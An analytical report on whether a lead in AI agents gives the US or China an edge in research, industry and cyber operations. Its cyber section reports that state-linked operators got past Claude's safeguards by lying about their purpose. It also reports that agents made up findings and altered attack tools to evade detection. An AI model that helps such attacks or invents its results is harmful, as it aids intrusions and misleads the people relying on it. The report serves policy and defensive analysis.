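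Whitfill and Wu tested the objection with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In one, laboratories could largely replace compute with more research labour. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier models, they could not. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a large model. If they can, good researchers can make up for scarce chips. But if every promising idea needs a test near full size, a million extra agents would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

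One reply is that agents also save compute. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up the training code for a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that real training runs would not speed up this much, since they start from better code. But even a modest saving would free chips for more experiments.

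Kwa replies that compute is growing too. It triples every year, and that alone multiplies effective research input by about 1.6. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times as fast.

Neither reply helps China much. Greater dependence on chips makes a sudden explosion in research less likely, but it also makes any acceleration favour the country with most of the chips more strongly. By the same formula, a Chinese laboratory with a fifth of its rival's research compute would need 3.7 times as much effective labour to match its pace of discovery. Agents could supply some of that labour, but they also need chips.

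Extra agents may also interfere with each other's work. Epoch AI points out that a laboratory needs ways to coordinate many agents on one project, and that coordination could become the bottleneck if the number of agents grows very quickly. Ten agents can test ten ideas at once, but they can't do the second step of a project before finishing the first.

### Running more agents than the rival

A country can also get more done with equally good agents by running more of them:

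agents running at once = inference compute / compute per agent

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) applied this to the AI hardware that the world could produce from 2025 through 2027, estimated from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory. Running around the clock on today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. At 168 hours a week per agent and 40 per employee, that is about 33 million to 167 million agents at once. The same hardware would run about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

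Suppose country A has a million chips for running agents and country B has 200,000. Each agent attempts one task a day, and each chip runs ten agents, so A has ten million agents and B has two million. But B's model is better.

| Kind of task | A's success rate | B's success rate | Tasks A finishes per day | Tasks B finishes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 95% | 9 million | 1.9 million |
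| Hard | 50% | 60% | 5 million | 1.2 million |
| Very hard | 5% | 30% | 0.5 million | 0.6 million |

With a fifth of the compute, B gets more done than A only if its success rate is more than five times as high. That is impossible on any task that A's agents complete at least 20 percent of the time. So a slightly better model can't make up for B's shortage of chips on ordinary work, but a much better one can on tasks that A's agents almost always fail. The example ignores the effort of finding out which of A's attempts failed, which could be large for very hard tasks.

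The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so it is in A's position, and it usually has the better model too. China's best chance of making up for this is to use less compute per agent. Li and Bye's figures imply that the same hardware runs 11 to 57 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on the most capable models, which is more than enough to offset a sevenfold disadvantage. China could plausibly field more agents than the United States for simple work. But American companies can run small models too, including DeepSeek's, so China would keep this advantage only where Americans chose models that use more compute than the job needed.

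Neither country can use all its chips this way. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Demand also matters, because agents produce nothing when they have no work to do. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of inference compute, which suggests that chips are the limit for now. Li and Bye are less sure that demand will keep up with the hardware now on order.

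The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6 times, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Measuring computing power in operations per second misses part of the improvement because agents also depend on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes these in a separate index. China has trouble getting the newest chips, so its share of the world's capacity to run agents may be smaller than its share of computing power.

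Starting from a seventh of the American total, China would need about 15 months to reach the present American level if its capacity also grew 4.6-fold a year (ln 7 / ln 4.6 ≈ 1.3 years). American capacity would have grown further by then. This 15-month delay is several times the lag between the two countries' best models in late 2026. To shorten it, a Chinese laboratory needs more chips or agents that use fewer of them, because reading papers or distilling Claude can't make up for a shortage of capacity.

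## What would a lead in agents mean for industry?

A lead in agents helps a country's industry only if its firms use the agents before foreign competitors get equally good ones. A lead of a few months would probably add about one percent or less to output, unless it tied customers to the leader's products for years. American companies earn most of the revenue from AI models, while Chinese firms are better placed in factories and robotics. Surveys disagree about which country uses AI more, and few of them cover agents.

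### Winning the new industry or spreading the technology

According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), Washington is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting advantage, while Beijing is betting that wide use will matter more, especially in factories and machines. Each bet is based on a theory of economic history.

The American bet rests on the theory that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry. Its firms reach the market first, earn high profits and spend them on staying ahead. They also set the technical standards others must follow, and related industries grow up around them. If this holds for agents, the country with the best ones would collect fees from customers worldwide, and its drug companies and chip designers would be the first to rebuild their work around agents. Even a short lead could then decide who dominates an industry for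 decades.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues against this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Economists use the term general-purpose technology for one that is useful in nearly every industry, such as electricity. Such a technology takes decades to raise productivity, because firms have to reorganise around it and find people who know how to use it. According to Ding's diffusion theory, the country that spreads the technology most widely gains the most, regardless of who invented it, and spreading it depends more on a large supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant laboratories.

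Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Ding emphasizes Britain's iron machinery rather than its lead in cotton and steam, which accounts usually stress. The machinery spread through many British trades because the country had plenty of mechanics who could build and repair it, although France had better scientific schools. In the second, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. American factories had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers. In the third, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to become the top economy. Ding argues that it didn't because computers were used more widely in American industry, which had far more software engineers.

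The main criticism is that three cases are too few to separate the effect of diffusion from other causes. The United States also had a huge home market and mass immigration, and Japan had a property crash and an ageing population. Detailed history can show that the diffusion explanation fits these cases, but not how much of the growth diffusion explains.

Agents might also spread differently from earlier technologies. An agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's accounts, whereas people had to rewire factories to use electric motors. If agents do much of the work of adoption themselves, diffusion could take years instead of decades, and the best agents would also spread fastest. The two theories would then favour the same country.

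Ding's theory does not automatically favour China either. In earlier work he judged that China was worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. That may still be true. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Chinese firms make relatively little use of cloud computing, and most firms would rent their agents through the cloud.

### AI Plus and OpenClaw

The Chinese government is trying to speed up AI adoption through a programme called AI Plus, which aims for 70 percent penetration in key industries by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to *Raising a Lobster* (Kalyani, 2026). The State Council's August 2025 document applies these targets to smart devices and agents together, so a workplace full of phones with AI assistants might count towards them. Meeting the targets would therefore be weak evidence of productivity gains. Local governments also offer grants and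 subsidies to firms that adopt agents. The China analyst Kyle Chan testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers were running several AI races at once and cared more about efficiency, adoption and physical machines than about reaching human-level AI first.

The most visible wave of agent adoption in China was of OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent for jobs such as handling email, which China had neither made nor planned. Kalyani wrote in April 2026 that China had passed the United States in total adoption, but gave no figures. Tencent built an OpenClaw agent into its messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu released versions that run on Chinese models.

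Kalyani attributes the craze partly to high youth unemployment, which makes people anxious to master AI, and partly to the needs of cloud companies. Tencent, for example, had built a lot of computing capacity that ordinary chatbots did not fully use. The government was less enthusiastic. China's cybersecurity agency issued warnings after attackers used OpenClaw's marketplace to spread malware disguised as useful tools, but the warnings did little to slow adoption.

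OpenClaw is good evidence that a country can spread agents quickly without inventing them. Chinese companies took a foreign scaffold, replaced the model and offered the result to an enormous number of existing users within weeks. This rapid rollout doesn't show that those users got much work out of it, and Kalyani expects the craze to pass.

American agents have spread with less spectacle but made much more money. SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, about 130 times Manus's in June. Some American adoption depends on Chinese models, though. CSIS notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the House Homeland Security Committee found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, often without anyone tracking them.

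### Surveys that contradict each other

CSIS compared three surveys of AI use in the United States and China, and each gave a different result. The table adds a newer survey on agents by the accounting firm KPMG, which Xinhua reported in *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026).

| Survey | What it measured | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% (United States) |
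| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use of AI overall | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Regular use for work | 25% (Greater China) | 15% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% (United States) |
| KPMG, October 2026 | Companies with agents in their IT departments | 81% | 69% (worldwide) |

By Microsoft's figures, Americans are much more likely to use AI, but China's larger population would still give it about 150 million working-age users to America's 58 million. The KPMG result is the only one about agents, and it compares China with the world, so it doesn't show whether American companies are ahead of or behind Chinese ones.

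Surveys of a single country disagree just as much. About 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). In a survey of executives from about the same time, 78 percent of American firms reported using it (NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*). The wording of the questions and the choice of firms probably explain most of the gap. A survey that gives a corner shop the same weight as a carmaker will produce a low number, and an executive can truthfully report that the firm uses AI if one department has a chatbot.

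Weak survey figures can also end up in models that look more rigorous than they are. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulated both economies with AI agents and concluded that China could catch up or partly overtake. But they had assumed that AI capability would develop more slowly in the United States, partly because of the 83-to-65 survey result from 2024. The Microsoft figures would have given them a reason to assume the opposite.

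How deeply firms use AI matters more than whether they use it, and most use was still shallow at the start of 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. In China, almost half of the companies in a survey of 205 executives said returns were below expectations, and many could not calculate their returns (Yicai Global, *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations*, 2026).

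The four-country survey ended in January 2026, before the use of agents rose sharply, so it mostly describes chatbots. Agents' share of the tokens on OpenRouter rose from 19 percent in December 2025 to 79 percent in November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Xinhua has since cited a November report in which 13.4 percent of Chinese companies had added "digital employees" to their official headcount and set performance targets for them, though the recruitment company behind the report may have an interest in promoting the idea.

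### Factories and robots

*AI Development in the United States and China*, a survey of 1,181 AI companies published by the American think tank RAND on 17 August 2026, received a lot of attention in Chinese media. Zhou (2026) reproduces it in English in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*. The survey covers firms that develop AI but not those that only use it, so it can't settle the argument about adoption. RAND started with 26,629 candidates and kept 743 American and 438 Chinese firms that had demonstrably built their own AI. A language model then searched for details of each firm, and people checked 25 of them by hand, according to 刘 (2026) in *美智库*.

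Chinese developers were twice as likely as American ones to work on manufacturing (30 percent versus 15 percent), and also more likely to work on transport and energy. American developers were more likely to work on healthcare, science and cybersecurity. Pure software companies made up 61 percent of the American sample and 26 percent of the Chinese one. More than half of the Chinese firms belonged to a diversified group, such as a carmaker or grid company, which gives them a ready customer for what they build.

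These percentages make the difference look larger than it is, because the American sample is bigger. They imply about 131 Chinese and 111 American developers in manufacturing, and 114 and 111 in transport. The difference remains large by count in humanoid robots. 虎嗅网's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026) gives shares of 12 and 2 percent, or about 53 Chinese firms and 15 American ones. The Chinese counts are probably too low, since Chinese firms publish less about themselves.

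China has a much clearer lead in factory robots. It had 2,027,200 in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States, according to CSIS. Most of them do fixed, repetitive jobs and use little AI. But a factory that already has robots, sensors and the technicians to maintain them has less to add before an agent can schedule repairs or adjust a production line.

In industry, a wider rollout can easily matter more than a better model. Suppose one country connects 1,000 factories to an agent that cuts their costs by 5 percent, and another connects 200 similar factories to a better agent that cuts costs by 7 percent. The first country saves more than three times as much. To match those savings, the second would need an agent that cut costs by 25 percent, and better reasoning will not achieve that if most of a factory's costs are steel and electricity.

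Luong argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that China's open models and its factories strengthen each other. Firms can cheaply adapt an open model to their own machines, and wide use leads to improvements and then to more use. Developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March. That shows how easily people can adapt open models, but most variants have nothing to do with factories, so it is weak evidence for the industrial part of the argument.

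Humanoid robots would be the most direct way to give an agent physical work. Chinese firms accounted for about 90 percent of worldwide shipments in 2025, and ITIF's *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026) attributes their success largely to low prices. Their share rose above 97 percent in the first half of 2026, according to OODA Loop's *China Humanoid Makers Hold 97% of Global Shipments, Report Says* (2026). But only about 19,100 humanoids shipped in those six months, equal to less than one percent of the ordinary robots in Chinese factories. At this stage, the figures are better evidence of who can manufacture humanoids cheaply than of how useful they are.

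Despite its robot numbers, China also depends on foreign suppliers. Japanese and European firms still dominate the market for traditional industrial robots, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) calls China a secondary player in making them. MERICS's *Embodied AI* reports that Chinese humanoid makers rely on Nvidia's chips and software. Under Ding's theory, this dependence doesn't matter much as long as Chinese factories can keep buying what they need, but export controls could stop them.

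The United States has its own advantage because agents now mostly handle code, documents and data, and the American economy consists largely of services. JPMorganChase notes that healthcare alone makes up nearly a fifth of the economy. If agents stay better at office work than at physical work for another decade, an equal rate of adoption in both countries would help the United States more than China.

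### Cheap models and the leader's profits

In July 2026, Chinese models took all five top places on OpenRouter for the first time and carried more than 60 percent of its traffic, according to *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026). In the week to 22 November, the six Chinese models in the top nine handled about 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*), while the three American models handled 19 trillion. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that it was the 30th week in a row that Chinese models had led.

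OpenRouter shows what software developers choose when they can compare prices and switch easily. It is a poor guide to the whole market because it leaves out customers who buy directly from AI companies and everyone who uses ChatGPT or DeepSeek's own app. Its users are also more technical and more careful about cost than most. 刘 cites another RAND analysis, based on web traffic, in which Chinese models had only about 13 percent of worldwide use, up from 3 percent. Price matters less to those users because free versions hide price differences from most people, as Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) point out in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*.

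The platform also handles less traffic than its headlines suggest. In late November it was processing 250 trillion tokens a week, or about 36 trillion a day. Fireworks, a single American company that hosts open models, was already processing more than 40 trillion a day in August, according to SemiAnalysis.

Tokens are an odd measure of success. Agents resend so much text that the average agent request in October contained about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person (凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026)). A model that developers choose for long, cheap, repetitive jobs will account for a much larger share of tokens than of revenue.

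In June, Anthropic's customers paid about 14 times as much per token as users of open-weight models did through Vercel, an American company that routes requests from finished applications to AI models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29 percent of its tokens but received under 4 percent of the spending, while Anthropic handled 32 percent of the tokens and received 61 percent of the spending. A month later, the open-weight share had risen to 36 percent of tokens and nearly 9 percent of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. One month is too short to establish a trend, but this is the first sign in these data that cheap models are taking revenue as well as traffic.

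A customer will pay more for a better agent only while it does something a cheaper one can't. Suppose a finished task is worth $100, the leader's agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a cheap agent succeeds 60 percent of the time for $1 per attempt. The cheap agent gains the customer an average of $60 − $1 = $59 per attempt, so the leader can charge up to $90 − $59 = $31. If the cheap agent improves to 88 percent, the most the leader can charge falls from $31 to $3, even though its agent is as good as before and still the best.

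This is why a twelve-month lead is worth so much more commercially than a three-month one. The leader can charge a high price only while the lead lasts, and then has to offer something new. American companies have done this so far by moving on to harder tasks. On OpenRouter, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of spending on writing new software in November, compared with 10.1 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro in second place.

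So far, falling prices have not reduced revenue. The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter dropped from $0.88 to $0.14 between January and November, but the number of paid tokens rose 52-fold, so total spending rose 8.4-fold. The move to cheaper open-weight models caused only 28 percent of the price drop, less than the 33 percent caused by lower charges for repeated text. Still, competition will probably keep prices down. Akimitsu puts the concentration index for the use of frontier models at about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine sellers of equal size, which is too many for any one to set prices easily.

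Chinese developers may not be able to keep prices this low forever. The House committee found that leading developers were making heavy losses, which state funds and subsidised computing helped to cover. It also found that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Higher prices would ease the pressure on American companies. Meanwhile, cheap agents benefit the firms that use them in both countries, which helps agents spread everywhere and makes it harder for either country to pull ahead.

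### What an eight-month lead adds to output

Suppose better agents add two percentage points to a country's annual growth, and its rival gets equally good agents eight months later. At the end of those eight months the leader's output is higher than it would have been by a factor of:

1.02^(8/12) ≈ 1.013

That is about 1.3 percent, or about $400 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one. After that both countries grow at the same faster pace, so the gap stays the same.

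| Extra growth per year | 3-month lead | 8-month lead | 5-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 points | 0.5% | 1.3% | 10.4% |
| 5 points | 1.2% | 3.3% | 27.6% |

Two points is a generous assumption. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over three years, or about 0.3 points a year. At that rate, an eight-month lead would be worth about 0.2 percent. The executives may have been too cautious, since they answered before most firms had tried agents.

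The 1.3 percent gap might also disappear. If agents eventually raise output by 10 percent everywhere and then stop adding to growth, the follower reaches the same level eight months after the leader. The leader keeps only the extra income it earned in the meantime, about 6.7 percent of one year's output (10% × 8/12).

The calculation assumes that firms adopt new agents as soon as they appear, which they don't. If Chinese firms adopted agents two years before American firms, the same two points of growth would put China 4 percent ahead, three times the effect of an eight-month lead in models. Differences in adoption between countries can easily last for years, while American and Chinese models have stayed within about 14 months of each other since 2023. This arithmetic supports Ding's theory more strongly than his three historical cases do.

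Compounding could make the effect much larger. If better agents helped the leader develop still better ones that its rival could not copy, the extra growth might be two points in the first year, three in the second and four in the third. Output would then be 9.3 percent higher after three years. But the lead would have to last three years, and Chinese developers have so far caught up with each advance within months.

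Locked-in customers could turn a short technical lead into a long commercial one. If the leader's firms kept enough foreign customers to add half a percentage point to annual growth for ten years, output would be 5.1 percent higher. The evidence for such lock-in is mixed. Models are easy to swap on services like Vercel's, where DeepSeek went from under 1 percent of tokens in April to second place in July, partly by taking share from Google. Switching gets harder once a company has built a model into its products. The House committee warns that replacing one can take months, though that is still far less than ten years. Agents that have learned a firm's procedures and hold years of its records might be harder to replace, but few firms have used one for long enough to find out.

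Of these effects, control of standards would last longest, because other companies build products that depend on them. It is also the least certain, since an open standard earns its creator little directly. China published national standards for humanoid robots in 2026. Because Chinese factories make nearly all the humanoid robots shipped, foreign suppliers of parts and software may have to follow those standards even if the best agents are American.

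## What would a lead in agents mean for cyber operations?

Cyber operations, which include breaking into computer networks and defending them, are the area of security where a lead in agents is easiest to measure, because testers can build a network and record how far an agent gets through it. American models were well ahead in the summer of 2026. But the lead lasts only months, defenders need much of that time to install fixes, and foreign hackers can use American agents.

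### Kimi K3 against the best American models

CAISI and its UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot announced it. Their main test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step path to full compromise, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines results from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with exact percentages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

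| Result | Best American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average step reached, of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |
| The Last Ones: runs that completed the path | 6 or 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | not reported |
| ExploitBench: overall score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench: tasks with the most severe class of exploit, of 41 | 20 on average | 0 | 0 |

ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. The most severe class of exploit lets an attacker take over the target.

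The exploit result is the stronger evidence because chance is very unlikely to explain a difference between 0 and 20 out of 41. One success in ten runs, by contrast, is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. K3's overall cyber rating has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench.

The Last Ones is also easier to attack than a real company network. It has no active defenders or defensive software, its builders included a path for the attacker to find, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. An agent with a one in ten success rate would have a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts, about the same as the best American model in a single attempt. On a defended network, each failed attempt would give defenders a chance to notice the attack.

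The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. They didn't need to for K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

The security company Irregular found similar results in a separate test. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model had solved at the end of 2025. But it solved none of the hardest tasks, which involve real targets. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long tasks than to a lack of basic hacking knowledge.

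### The lag in months

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both recent models tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

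The range understates V4 Pro's lag. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on long attacks must therefore have been more than seven months. But a full-length run cost only about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for either Opus model.

CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. In the same evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. The gap was large despite the short lag because Mythos Preview, announced only two months after Opus 4.6, was a big improvement on it. UK AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict how quickly open-weight models would make the same improvement.

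Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. K3, which came out 100 days after Mythos Preview was announced, also completed it, but only once. The lag was therefore just over three months for a first success and longer for reliable success.

Moonshot then removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse, The Next Web reported in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, but K3 had scored only 33 percent. K3 scored a similar 32 percent on ExploitBench, so the test is probably not much easier than ExploitBench. If so, Chinese models narrowed the gap considerably in three months, and the public version of K3.1 Pro is less capable at hacking than what Moonshot can build.

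The Decoder suggests that K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had distilled Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable. If that explanation is right, the improvement by October means Moonshot must have found another way to teach the skill. It could have used reinforcement learning, since a computer can check whether an exploit works.

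American models have also improved. On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. There is no Chinese result to compare yet, but UK AISI expects to test other developers' models later.

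### Chinese operators with an American agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms that a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

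The agent did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as what to steal. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The operators had got past Claude's safeguards by lying about their purpose.

The agent also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that some researchers doubt the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported. Anthropic had records of the campaign, but it also sells the agent it was describing.

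Even on a sceptical reading, the American lead in agents did not stop a rival state from using an American agent. Anyone who can open an account, or steal access to someone else's, can use the leader's agent. The operators could have run a Chinese open-weight model on their own servers, where no American company would have seen them. Their choice of Claude suggests they thought it was enough of an improvement to justify the risk of detection.

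The United States did get some benefit from its lead, because Anthropic could see the operation. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts, warned victims and passed information to the authorities. As Chinese models improve, Chinese hackers will have less reason to use American ones, and American companies will see less of what they do.

By 2026 many other groups were working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found agents doing much of the work for every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One group with links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic also disrupted an operation in which Chinese undergraduates produced exploits. One attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks, which a ban on foreign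 customers would not have prevented.

All of these attackers used Anthropic's weaker models. The company found no cyber misuse of its Mythos or Fable models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may be working, but Anthropic can only report the misuse it detects.

### What Mythos Preview's head start bought

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company first gave access to selected defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

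The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws after a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Finding flaws had become easy, and work piled up at the next stages. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects provides the clearest figures.

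| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate of what it had found | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The maintainers had fixed only 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them. This figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was, because most of the reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. Still, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code were much faster, using the weaker Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic has since shifted its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

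A fix protects a computer only once someone installs it. Suppose defenders have a head start of H months, a fix takes d months to produce, and half of the remaining computers install it every h months. When attackers get an equally good agent, the share of computers still exposed is:

0.5^((H − d)/h)

| Head start | Half install every 2 months | Half install every month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% exposed | 50% exposed |
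| 6 months | 25% exposed | 6% exposed |
| 10 months | 6% exposed | 0.4% exposed |

The numbers are invented, with a fix assumed to take two months to produce. In this example, installing fixes twice as fast can help defenders as much as extending a six-month lead to ten months. The formula also overstates the benefit to defenders, because some old machines never get updates and no lead will protect them.

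Nobody knows exactly how long the head start was. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, one of them would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. CSIS wrote in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* in July that, by most assessments, China would have such capabilities in slightly less than a year, if it did not have them already. If China already had them privately, American defenders had less time than the lag in public models suggested.

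Repairing shared software also gives the leader little advantage over its rival. A fix to Linux or Firefox protects Chinese computers as well as American ones. A head start would let the leader repair some flaws and keep others secret for spying, but its own computers would stay exposed to anyone else who found the unrepaired flaws.

Anthropic has tried to keep some of the defenders' advantage after the head start ends. Since October 2026, qualified security teams have been able to apply for its strongest models with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks. This helps only while attackers lack an equally strong model without safeguards.

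### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

For months after Mythos Preview, evidence of better defence was stronger than evidence of more attacks. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably by late September. In November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, though experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

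Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. That report may not contradict the earlier statements, which compared attacks with the large number of newly found flaws. The attackers in the later report mostly exploited old weaknesses.

They used freely available agent software, much of it originally built for testing an organisation's own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they ran this software on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them.

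The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) also had some good news for defenders. The agents were noisy and easy to detect, at least for now, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Well-run organisations therefore had much less to fear than badly run ones.

"A marked rise" is imprecise, and some of these attacks may have replaced ones that people would have carried out by hand. Still, the rise is evidence that attackers could use a cheap agent, rather than the world's best, against organisations with weak defences. A country can therefore suffer more attacks even while its own laboratories lead in agents.

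### Do agents favour attackers or defenders?

David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Defenders can't yet use agents as freely because autonomous defence is not mature enough to rely on. Researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute make a similar argument in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026). One person can run an attacking agent with little equipment, while an organisation has to connect a defending agent to its systems, test it and coordinate the people who depend on it. An attacker can usually try again after an agent makes a mistake, but a hospital may have to postpone surgery if its agent wrongly shuts down part of its network.

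Agents could also help attackers evade detection. When security products detected the tools of a Russian-linked group described in Anthropic's September report, the group's agents altered the tools until they were no longer detected. Detection used to set attackers back weeks, and agents could make that delay very short.

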